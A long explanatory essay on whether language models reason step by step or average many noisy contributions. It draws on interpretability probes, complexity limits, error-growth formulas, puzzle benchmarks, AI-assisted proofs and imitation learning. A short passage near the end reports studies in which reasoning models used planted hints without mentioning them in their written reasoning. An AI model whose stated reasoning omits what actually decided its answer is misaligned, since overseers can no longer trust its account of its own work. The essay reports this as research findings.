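Their study of rhyme looks at a choice that affects later words. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line that led up to "habit". The same kind of change at other positions did not affect the final word.

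In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found signs that the model had chosen an end word in advance in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always choose one in advance or their substitute model has no features for some of the words. When the model does choose in advance, one forward pass sets the end word, which then influences the later passes that produce the words leading up to it.

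Scale may change a model's parts as well as add more of them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used largely the same features for the central steps in each language. They then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This compares only two models, but if scale only added more of the same voters, we would not expect the larger model to develop more general concepts.

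### Small models that solve school problems

Large models are trained on so much text that nobody can be sure which problems it included. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial maths problems. Each problem states how some quantities depend on others, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, with the sentences in random order. The model must write out a solution step by step. The harder set allows at least 90 trillion solution patterns, far too many for a small model to memorise, and none of those in the tests appeared in training.

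A 12-layer model trained on problems of up to 21 operations solved 84% of problems with 32 operations. It also wrote almost no unnecessary steps. If a problem defines X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, the shortest way to find Y skips E. To leave E out, the model has to identify the quantities it needs before it writes about them.

Ye and colleagues looked for that information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact from the model's state while leaving the model almost entirely unchanged. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the probe was 95.5% to 99.6% accurate, depending on problem length, in predicting whether a given quantity was necessary. The same kind of probe did much worse on an untrained network.

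The probe could detect from early layers whether quantities close to the question were necessary, but it needed deeper layers to do so for quantities up to eight links away. The network appears to work backwards from the question, layer by layer, so depth mattered a great deal. On problems with 32 operations, a model with 4 wide layers scored 27%, while one with 20 narrow layers scored 87% even though it had about half as many parameters. Ye and colleagues suggest that Kaplan and colleagues could have missed such a difference because maths makes up a tiny fraction of ordinary training text.

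The probing results on mistakes help show which errors averaging can remove. When a model computed something it didn't need, the probe had usually classified that quantity as necessary before the solution began. Many wrong solutions likewise started with a quantity that the model's state wrongly marked as ready to compute. These errors come from how the model processed the problem, and only partly from the random choice of words. Sampling a second solution would often repeat them, because every sample starts from the same processing of the question.

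A probe shows that information is present in the model's state, but changing that information and seeing the answer change would be stronger evidence that the model uses it. The models were also small and trained only on these problems. Csordás and colleagues found little sign that ordinary models use more layers on longer problems, so the layer-by-layer planning may depend on heavy training on one kind of task.

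### What individual neurons do

For years, few researchers expected to learn much from individual neurons in a language model. Anthropic (2022) observed that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to a single concept. The usual explanation was superposition, which would give each neuron several unrelated functions.

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, disputed this in the autumn of 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, with 2–4% not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many of the weak activations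 one includes and what one accepts as a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in its routed expert blocks raised loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Using a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing a neuron.

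If these results hold, most neurons are not interchangeable. A neuron for the Titanic can't replace one that helps with subtraction, and most neurons contribute little on any given word. But neurons with specific functions can still be redundant if those functions overlap.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a similar pattern in how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. As in the arithmetic circuits, many components each contribute something different to the same result.

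Critics have questioned how far Goodfire's results extend. The figure for weak activations comes from a single model and leaves out a block of neurons that is active on every word. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons once that block counts, compared with the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The same post tested 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9%:

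| | Smallest Gemma 3 model | Largest Gemma 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 270 million | 27 billion |
| Share of neurons needed per word | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Number of neurons needed per word | 14,000 | 286,000 |

Larger models therefore use a smaller fraction of their neurons on each word but many more neurons in total. This fits the voting account if the additional neurons repeat existing clues but counts against it if they supply new ones, and the number of neurons alone doesn't show which they do.

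testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the findings depend on the texts Goodfire used. The post asks for tests on nonsense, on malicious prompts and on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron with a tidy job in ordinary prose might behave differently there. For someone with an unusual question, that is the case of most interest.

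Work outside Goodfire also supports studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of specially trained features. This makes the method practical on more prompts, but it does not show how many computations have a structure people can follow.

### How much of a model these cases cover

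Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those, the diagrams explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another.

Explanations may also be too easy to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics detected apparent emotional responses in a dead fish. The paper describes similar failures in AI research, where common methods, including some that intervene on the network, produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Comparing the maths probes with a scrambled helix and an untrained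 network guards against this, as does a specific prediction such as "Sacramento", which a spurious explanation would be unlikely to get right.

These studies show that trained models contain circuits that compute answers in ordered steps. How often models use such circuits is unknown, because none of the studies counted them across a random sample of ordinary requests. The share of prompts that could be analyzed, a quarter, is a poor estimate of that frequency because the method works best when a few parts have clear roles. If a model reached an answer by averaging thousands of nearly identical contributions, the diagram would probably be too tangled to read, and the prompt would be counted as a failure.

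## Testing multi-step reasoning: altered puzzles, long calculations and open problems

The circuits behind "Austin" and "rabbit" took only a few steps. A long calculation or a proof takes hundreds or thousands, most of which depend on earlier results. If a model only averaged many rough attempts at an answer, it should fail at such tasks. Researchers have therefore tested models on puzzles they can lengthen and, more recently, on mathematical problems that nobody had solved.

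### What one forward pass cannot do

Suppose a model is given a written list of swaps for five cups and has to say where each cup ends up. Working down the list takes one step per swap, because the effect of each swap depends on where the cups already are. A network with 64 layers has only 64 successive steps in a forward pass, however long the list is.

The network could handle more than 64 swaps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight rounds would be enough for 256 swaps. But each doubling of the list requires another round, so any network with a fixed number of layers will fail on a long enough list.

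Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a general version of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. A circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer can compute in one forward pass, if the circuit can use gates that count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a threshold. Such a gate in effect takes a vote, so a single pass can do no more than a fixed number of rounds of voting, each working on the results of the last.

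The theorem assumes that as the input gets longer, the number of layers stays the same and the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only slowly. The conclusion that such a network cannot solve the cup problem also depends on a standard assumption in complexity theory, that slightly deeper circuits can solve some problems that fixed-depth ones cannot. Even with this limit, a few rounds of voting are enough to sort a list or multiply two long numbers.

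A chain of thought lifts the limit, because the model runs another forward pass for each word it writes. In the cups example, it can write down the new arrangement after every swap, so no pass has to work out more than one swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of written steps grow as some power of the input's length, such as its square. They proved that transformers can then solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a power of the input's length. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them or that a real model will complete a thousand steps without a mistake.

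### How errors grow with length

Slips multiply, as they did when models with damaged layers wrote out long solutions: at 99% per step, a model completes 100 dependent steps without error only 37% of the time. Voting can help a great deal here, but the result depends on what the voters vote on:

| Method | Chance of a correct 100-step solution |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 37% |
| Vote of three at every step, independent errors | 97% |
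| Vote of three at every step, a fifth of errors shared by all three | 80% |
| Three whole solutions, at least two of them right | 30% |

With independent errors, two or more of the three voters go wrong on about 0.03% of steps, and 0.9997 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.97. If a fifth of the errors are common to all the voters, no number of voters can raise the result above 82%. Voting on whole solutions does worse than a single attempt, because each voter is right less than half the time. (A vote on final answers alone could still succeed if the wrong answers were scattered.)

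In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues applied step-by-step voting to the Tower of Hanoi. The goal of this puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Software asked a small model for one move at a time, repeated the question until one answer was far enough ahead of the others, and threw out badly formed replies. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

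This result is close to the strongest support the voting account could get, since many unreliable answers together produced a very reliable one. But the researchers had divided the problem into steps themselves, and the prompt contained the strategy, so the voting corrected errors the model made in carrying out a plan it had been given.

### A formula for accumulated errors

In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) replace the simplest assumption about how errors build up, that they occur independently and at a constant rate. At each step of a long addition, a model should attend only to two digits and a carry. They assume that attention does this slightly wrong, that small errors from all the other digits accumulate, and that the model writes a wrong digit only when the total crosses a threshold.

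If *c* is the length of the task, their formula for accuracy is

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version, which stops the same integral partway. The formula has two adjustable parameters. The noise rate, *r*, measures how much error each symbol contributes. The other parameter, *q*, is roughly the number of wrong symbols that compete with the right one. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

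accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

We can compare this with constant slips by choosing *r* = 0.0001 and a slip rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length of task | Errors that build up to a threshold | Constant chance of a slip per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Under the threshold formula, a model looks nearly perfect on short tasks but gets worse quickly as tasks get longer, so someone who tested it at length 50 would have little warning of how it performs at 200. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it does so well on short tasks because it has to choose a definite symbol at every step, which discards any error too small to change the choice. Choosing a symbol corrects errors without averaging, as the dials in the addition circuits do.

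Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding, multiplying and the Tower of Hanoi, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The experiments used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model and length. The formula fitted nearly every curve well, though it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. It failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that Pro was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted when a new prompt made Pro follow one digit-by-digit procedure.

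A smooth curve with two parameters, refitted for each model and task, can match many declines in accuracy from 100% towards zero, so the fit alone is modest evidence about the cause. Testing a prompt change based on the theory gives stronger evidence. If errors occur because attention goes to the wrong digits, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli told Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels the hundreds digit, for example, with *x*². Flash multiplied more accurately with this prompt than Pro did with the ordinary one.

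The formula doesn't show whether the errors are independent. If they were, their total variance would grow in proportion to the length of the task, but if they were all in the same direction, it would grow with the square of the length. Raju and Netrapalli assume the latter because a task with only ten different digits keeps repeating the same errors. But they report that assuming independence fits about as well, although the resulting values of *q* are harder to interpret.

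### School problems with the numbers changed

Two papers from Apple became the best-known evidence that language models do not reason. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues made templates with replaceable names and numbers from 100 word problems in GSM8K, a popular school-maths test, and generated 50 versions of each. A pupil who understands the method, rather than having memorised the answers, should do about equally well on all the versions.

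Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions of the problems than on the originals, though GPT-4o's score barely fell. Lengthening the problems lowered scores more. Adding two clauses cut the score of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, from about 79% to 42%.

Another variant added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. GPT-4o's score fell from 95.2% on GSM8K to 63.1% on problems with such remarks. The score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 94.9% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning.

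Their evidence from changed numbers is weaker than it first appeared. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 90% chance of answering each one correctly will typically score about three points above or below 90 by luck alone. Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the reported variation was due to luck, and that the templates often produced larger numbers than the original problems, which made the arithmetic harder.

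Luck can't explain the kiwi result, which is the more interesting one for the voting account. Numbers in school problems nearly always matter, so a model trained on such problems will tend to use every number it sees, and its samples will share this error. If most samples subtract the five kiwis, a majority vote will return the wrong answer, 185. The reasoning model lost about half as many points as GPT-4o, which suggests that written steps partly corrected an error that more votes might not have corrected.

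### The Illusion of Thinking and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles whose length they could control exactly: the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, block stacking, and a river crossing in which some pairs of passengers must not meet without protection. They compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, with similar models that answered directly, and checked every move by simulation.

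The models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds of model failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, though their length limit allowed them to write more. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much, which surprised the researchers, since following a procedure should be easier than inventing one.

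Alex Lawsen soon published a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude as co-author. He later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve an answer. The first is that the researchers marked models wrong for failing to write answers that exceeded their output limit. A puzzle with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, that is some 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. This objection doesn't explain the failures at ten disks, where the 1,023 moves would take only about 10,000 tokens, unless models stop early because the list is long and repetitive.

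The other objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three, yet models were marked as failing these puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments and confirmed the problem. When given only solvable versions, models could handle more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

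Lawsen also pointed out that models could write a short program to solve the puzzle, which requires knowing the method but not making thousands of moves without error. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), Song, Yue and Zhang gave models a code interpreter and a place to store notes. With these tools, reasoning models outperformed non-reasoning models at every level of difficulty. This answers the original criticism if the question is whether models understand the puzzle, since a person who can program the Tower of Hanoi understands it even if they lose track after 200 moves by hand. But a model that has to act without tools will still lose track.

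Raju and Netrapalli's version of the puzzle separates execution from planning more clearly. They used ten disks with shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and asked only for the first *c* moves. The prompt explained that the disk to move is given by the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counting from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so the third disk moves. Although the models did not have to plan, accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, following the curve that Raju and Netrapalli's formula predicts.

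Accumulated slips are thus enough to produce a collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, but they don't explain all of the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It failed the river crossing with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves. If only length mattered, the river crossing should have been easier. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the tower was more familiar from training. The tower also follows a simple repeating pattern, while the crossing requires looking ahead.

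### From olympiad problems to open ones

Apple's tests measured how models fail on artificial tasks, and by the time of the second paper models were already doing well on real mathematics. Wei of OpenAI described this progress to Scientific American in terms of how long problems take a person who is good at maths. About two years earlier, his team had been thinking about school problems that take seconds. They moved on to contest problems that take about ten minutes, and in July 2025 to the International Mathematical Olympiad, which allows an average of 90 minutes per problem. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems that year, a gold-medal score.

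Olympiad problems have known solutions, and similar problems may appear in the training text. Open problems avoid this concern because no one has solved them yet. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make it grow much faster. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangement gives at least *n* raised to the power 1 + δ such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

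The proof's steps have to come in order. Grids do well because many whole-number points lie at the same distance from the centre. For example, (5, 0), (4, 3) and (3, 4) are all five units away. The model replaced the number system behind the grid with more complicated ones that have richer symmetries. It had to show that such systems exist before it could use them to place any points. The tools for showing this come from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. External mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

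The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI says no surrounding software searched through proof strategies for it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the problem as solved "in one shot" and contrasts this with the claim from a year earlier that such models only appear to think.

Two results from November 2026 go much further. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the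 proof. Some of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

Four days later, OpenAI released a 111-page proof about matrix multiplication, an operation on square tables of numbers that takes up much of the world's computing. Mathematicians had conjectured that multiplying two tables could take hardly more work than writing them down, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI's proof refutes this, and the exponent has been formalised and checked in Lean. Any method for tables with *n* rows needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, according to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report. For 10,000 rows that is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the schoolbook method. In October OpenAI had published a method whose work grows at the rate of *n*^(9/4),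 and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. That method and the new lower bound together fix the exponent at exactly 9/4.

Someone could conceivably find a clever arrangement of points by trial and error. But the matrix result covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so establishing it takes an argument rather than any number of examples.

### How much sampling and checking could explain

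A sceptic might reply that these systems write enormous numbers of attempts and a checker picks out the lucky one. How far luck can go depends on how often each step is right. With a perfect checker and a proof of 100 dependent steps:

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that a whole attempt is right | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 3 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 170 |
| 90% | 0.003% | 38,000 |
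| 50% | about 1 in 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ |

Sampling can turn a small chance of success into a near-certainty, but it can't make up for a model that is guessing. Checking each step as it is written greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time would need only about 200 attempts to finish a 100-step proof if it could discard every wrong step immediately. But a checker like Lean can only tell whether a step is valid, and most valid steps don't advance the proof, so the model still has to choose ones that do.

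The Riemann proof must have relied heavily on checking. If each of its 17 million lines had a 99.99% chance of being right, the first draft would contain about 1,700 mistakes. When software locates a mistake, a model can repair that part and leave the rest alone, so the finished proof can be far more reliable than the model that wrote it. The proof's correctness is therefore not evidence that Claude can write millions of lines without a mistake.

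The model also did not work alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he had the initial idea of combining two approaches in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, by his account, Claude "far outpaced" him. He expected one of its suggestions, about how long a certain chain of transformations should be, to astonish other mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts the months Alpöge spent working with Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

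OpenAI's results also involve selection among problems. 凤凰网 reports that by late November the company's collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 series, and its models had received about 4,000 research problems in all. If each series answers one problem, the success rate is a little over 9%. A mathematician who brings one particular problem to such a model should expect odds closer to 9% than to what the announcements suggest. The same issue came up in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the total cost of finding ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

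But choosing among problems can't create a proof. The selected results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, which is enough to make many attempts and abandon bad ones, but not enough to make 10³⁰ attempts. To solve even a few per cent of problems that had defeated specialists, the model must choose useful steps far more often than it would by chance.

Voting explains even less of this than sampling does. Two independent attempts at a proof will hardly ever match word for word, so no proof is the most common. Voting line by line doesn't work either, because line 40 of one attempt depends on definitions and results in its own first 39 lines and would make no sense after another attempt's first 39 lines. Voters can agree on the next line only if they share every line before it, so something has to produce those lines first. Layers may still average their errors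 as the model chooses each word, so the voting account could be right about a single forward pass but explain little about how the model constructs a proof.

Proofs are also harder to check outside formal languages. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research problems and warned that, unlike competition answers, such proofs are hard to judge without experts. A system can't discard thousands of bad attempts if a specialist has to read each one.

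### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Much of the skill of reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, have it write many solutions, and adjust its parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve. The second possibility is close to nostalgebraist's idea that progress is mostly de-noising.

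*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems each solved at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts at each problem.

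Some invented figures show how that can happen:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the model can solve, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Chance of success per attempt on those | 5% | 80% |
| Average score with one attempt | 4.5 | 56 |
| Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts | 90 | 70 |

In this example, training makes the model twelve times more useful to someone who asks once, but narrows the range of problems it can solve over repeated attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They also found that a model could gain new abilities by imitating a stronger one.

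Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts gets the right answer also counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American contest that researchers often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of the problems they checked. Wen and colleagues (2025), however, had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer on recent AIME contests. Under this stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

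Other researchers replied by looking for problems that a model could not solve at all before training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had performed worst. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reports an experiment with made-up functions that alter strings of letters. A model that already knew each function learned by reinforcement to apply one to the result of another, and could then handle longer chains than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same exercises did not have this effect.

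The two positions differ less than they seem to, because on long problems greater consistency can amount to a new ability. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99%. The model was already likely to get each step right, so in one sense nothing is new. On a 100-step solution, however, its chance of success rises from 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3. Even with 1,024 attempts, the original model would have had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution. Whether one describes training as adding an ability or removing errors therefore depends mostly on how many attempts one allows.

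### Whether answers depend on the written steps

A model that writes out steps might still have reached its answer first and filled in the steps afterwards. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this with small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained probes to read the values of A and B from a model's internal state at every point in the text.

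For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe recovered A only 18% of the time before the model began to write, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. Once the model was writing its solution, the probe recovered A nearly 100% of the time. It recovered B, which needs only one addition, about 50% of the time before writing began. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. When a puzzle included a variable that the answer didn't require, the probes never recovered it reliably, which suggests the model had not computed it.

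Kudo and colleagues then replaced parts of a model's internal state with values recorded from a different puzzle. This could change the final answer when they replaced values at the steps the model had written, especially the latest ones, but not when they replaced values at the original question after the steps were written. The model therefore reasons in the ordinary sense on these puzzles.

The puzzles were chosen so that models would need the written steps. On easier questions, answers depend less on those steps. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut a model's reasoning short at various points and asked for the answer. The written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three of the other tests, where the model could usually have given the same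 answer without it.

Written steps can also leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model can use a hint within a single forward pass, but when a calculation needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, the model has to do part of it in the written steps.

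## Learning from many fallible writers: common and rare knowledge

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday step by step, as it can a sum. For facts like that, it depends on what people wrote in its training text, and some of them were wrong. In this version of the voting account, the voters are those writers. Whether their errors cancel depends on how many wrote about the question and whether they made the same mistake.

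### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

In the example of the misdated battle, a perfectly trained model gives the wrong date 30% of the time, but a setting called temperature changes this. The software that picks each word raises every option's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

| Temperature | Right date | Wrong date |
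|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

At a low temperature the model nearly always gives the most common answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the writers.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that an imitator needs such a vote to beat its best writer, at least when every writer covers every question equally often. At temperature 1, the model's expected score is the average of the writers' scores, which can't exceed the best writer's score. At a low temperature the model can do better, even if it imitates only one writer. Suppose a chess player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and plays each of six other moves 10% of the time. A model that imitates this player at a low temperature will play the best move almost every time.

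Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real players' games. They trained transformers with about 50 million parameters on games from the Lichess website, written out as lists of moves. The models never saw a board or the rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500, with higher ratings meaning stronger players. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, and lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

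At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outplayed those players only at low temperatures. The third model never outplayed the players it was trained on.

The successes fit the idea that individual blunders cancel out. For the model with the lowest cap, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. On average, a move improved the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points, but the gain was much larger in a few positions.

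Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions that came up often, the stronger groups of players chose from a narrower range of moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. If so, the 1500 players play worse than the 2000 players because most of them make the same mistakes.

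Three models are weak evidence for this explanation. The diversity measure also omits most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. Two models levelled off near 1500 and the third didn't get past it, so 1500 may be the limit for such a small network playing without a board. A newer chess transformer, described in *CHSM8* (2026), beat the model trained on players up to 1500 by 163 games to 7, with 30 draws. *CHSM8* describes a large gap as expected because of the rating cap, but the two models differ in more than their training data.

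Zhang and colleagues claim only that voting removes errors. They write that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Specialists and popular errors

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied facts instead of chess. They invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained GPT-2 on the results. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. Because the wrong answers were scattered, the right one was usually still the most probable. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

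Real misconceptions are shared by many people, so they don't scatter like this. Suppose 5 specialists know the truth about a topic and 95 other people believe the same falsehood. If everybody writes one text, the right answer appears in 5% of the texts. If each specialist writes 40, it appears in 200 of 295 texts, or 68%, and a model that picks the most common answer will be right.

Abreu and colleagues found a large benefit from this kind of specialisation. Even when each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. But the false statements appear to have been random substitutions rather than repetitions of one popular myth, so the experiment is a better test of specialisation than of whether a model can resist a common misconception.

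No expert knew the answers to some of the questions, because answering them required combining one expert's fact with another's. A vote among the experts therefore could not have produced those answers. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

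In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how well models answer questions that few people have written about. They searched the training text of several open models for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

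The rare questions were not simply harder, since people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original collection, while both versions did badly on those that had few.

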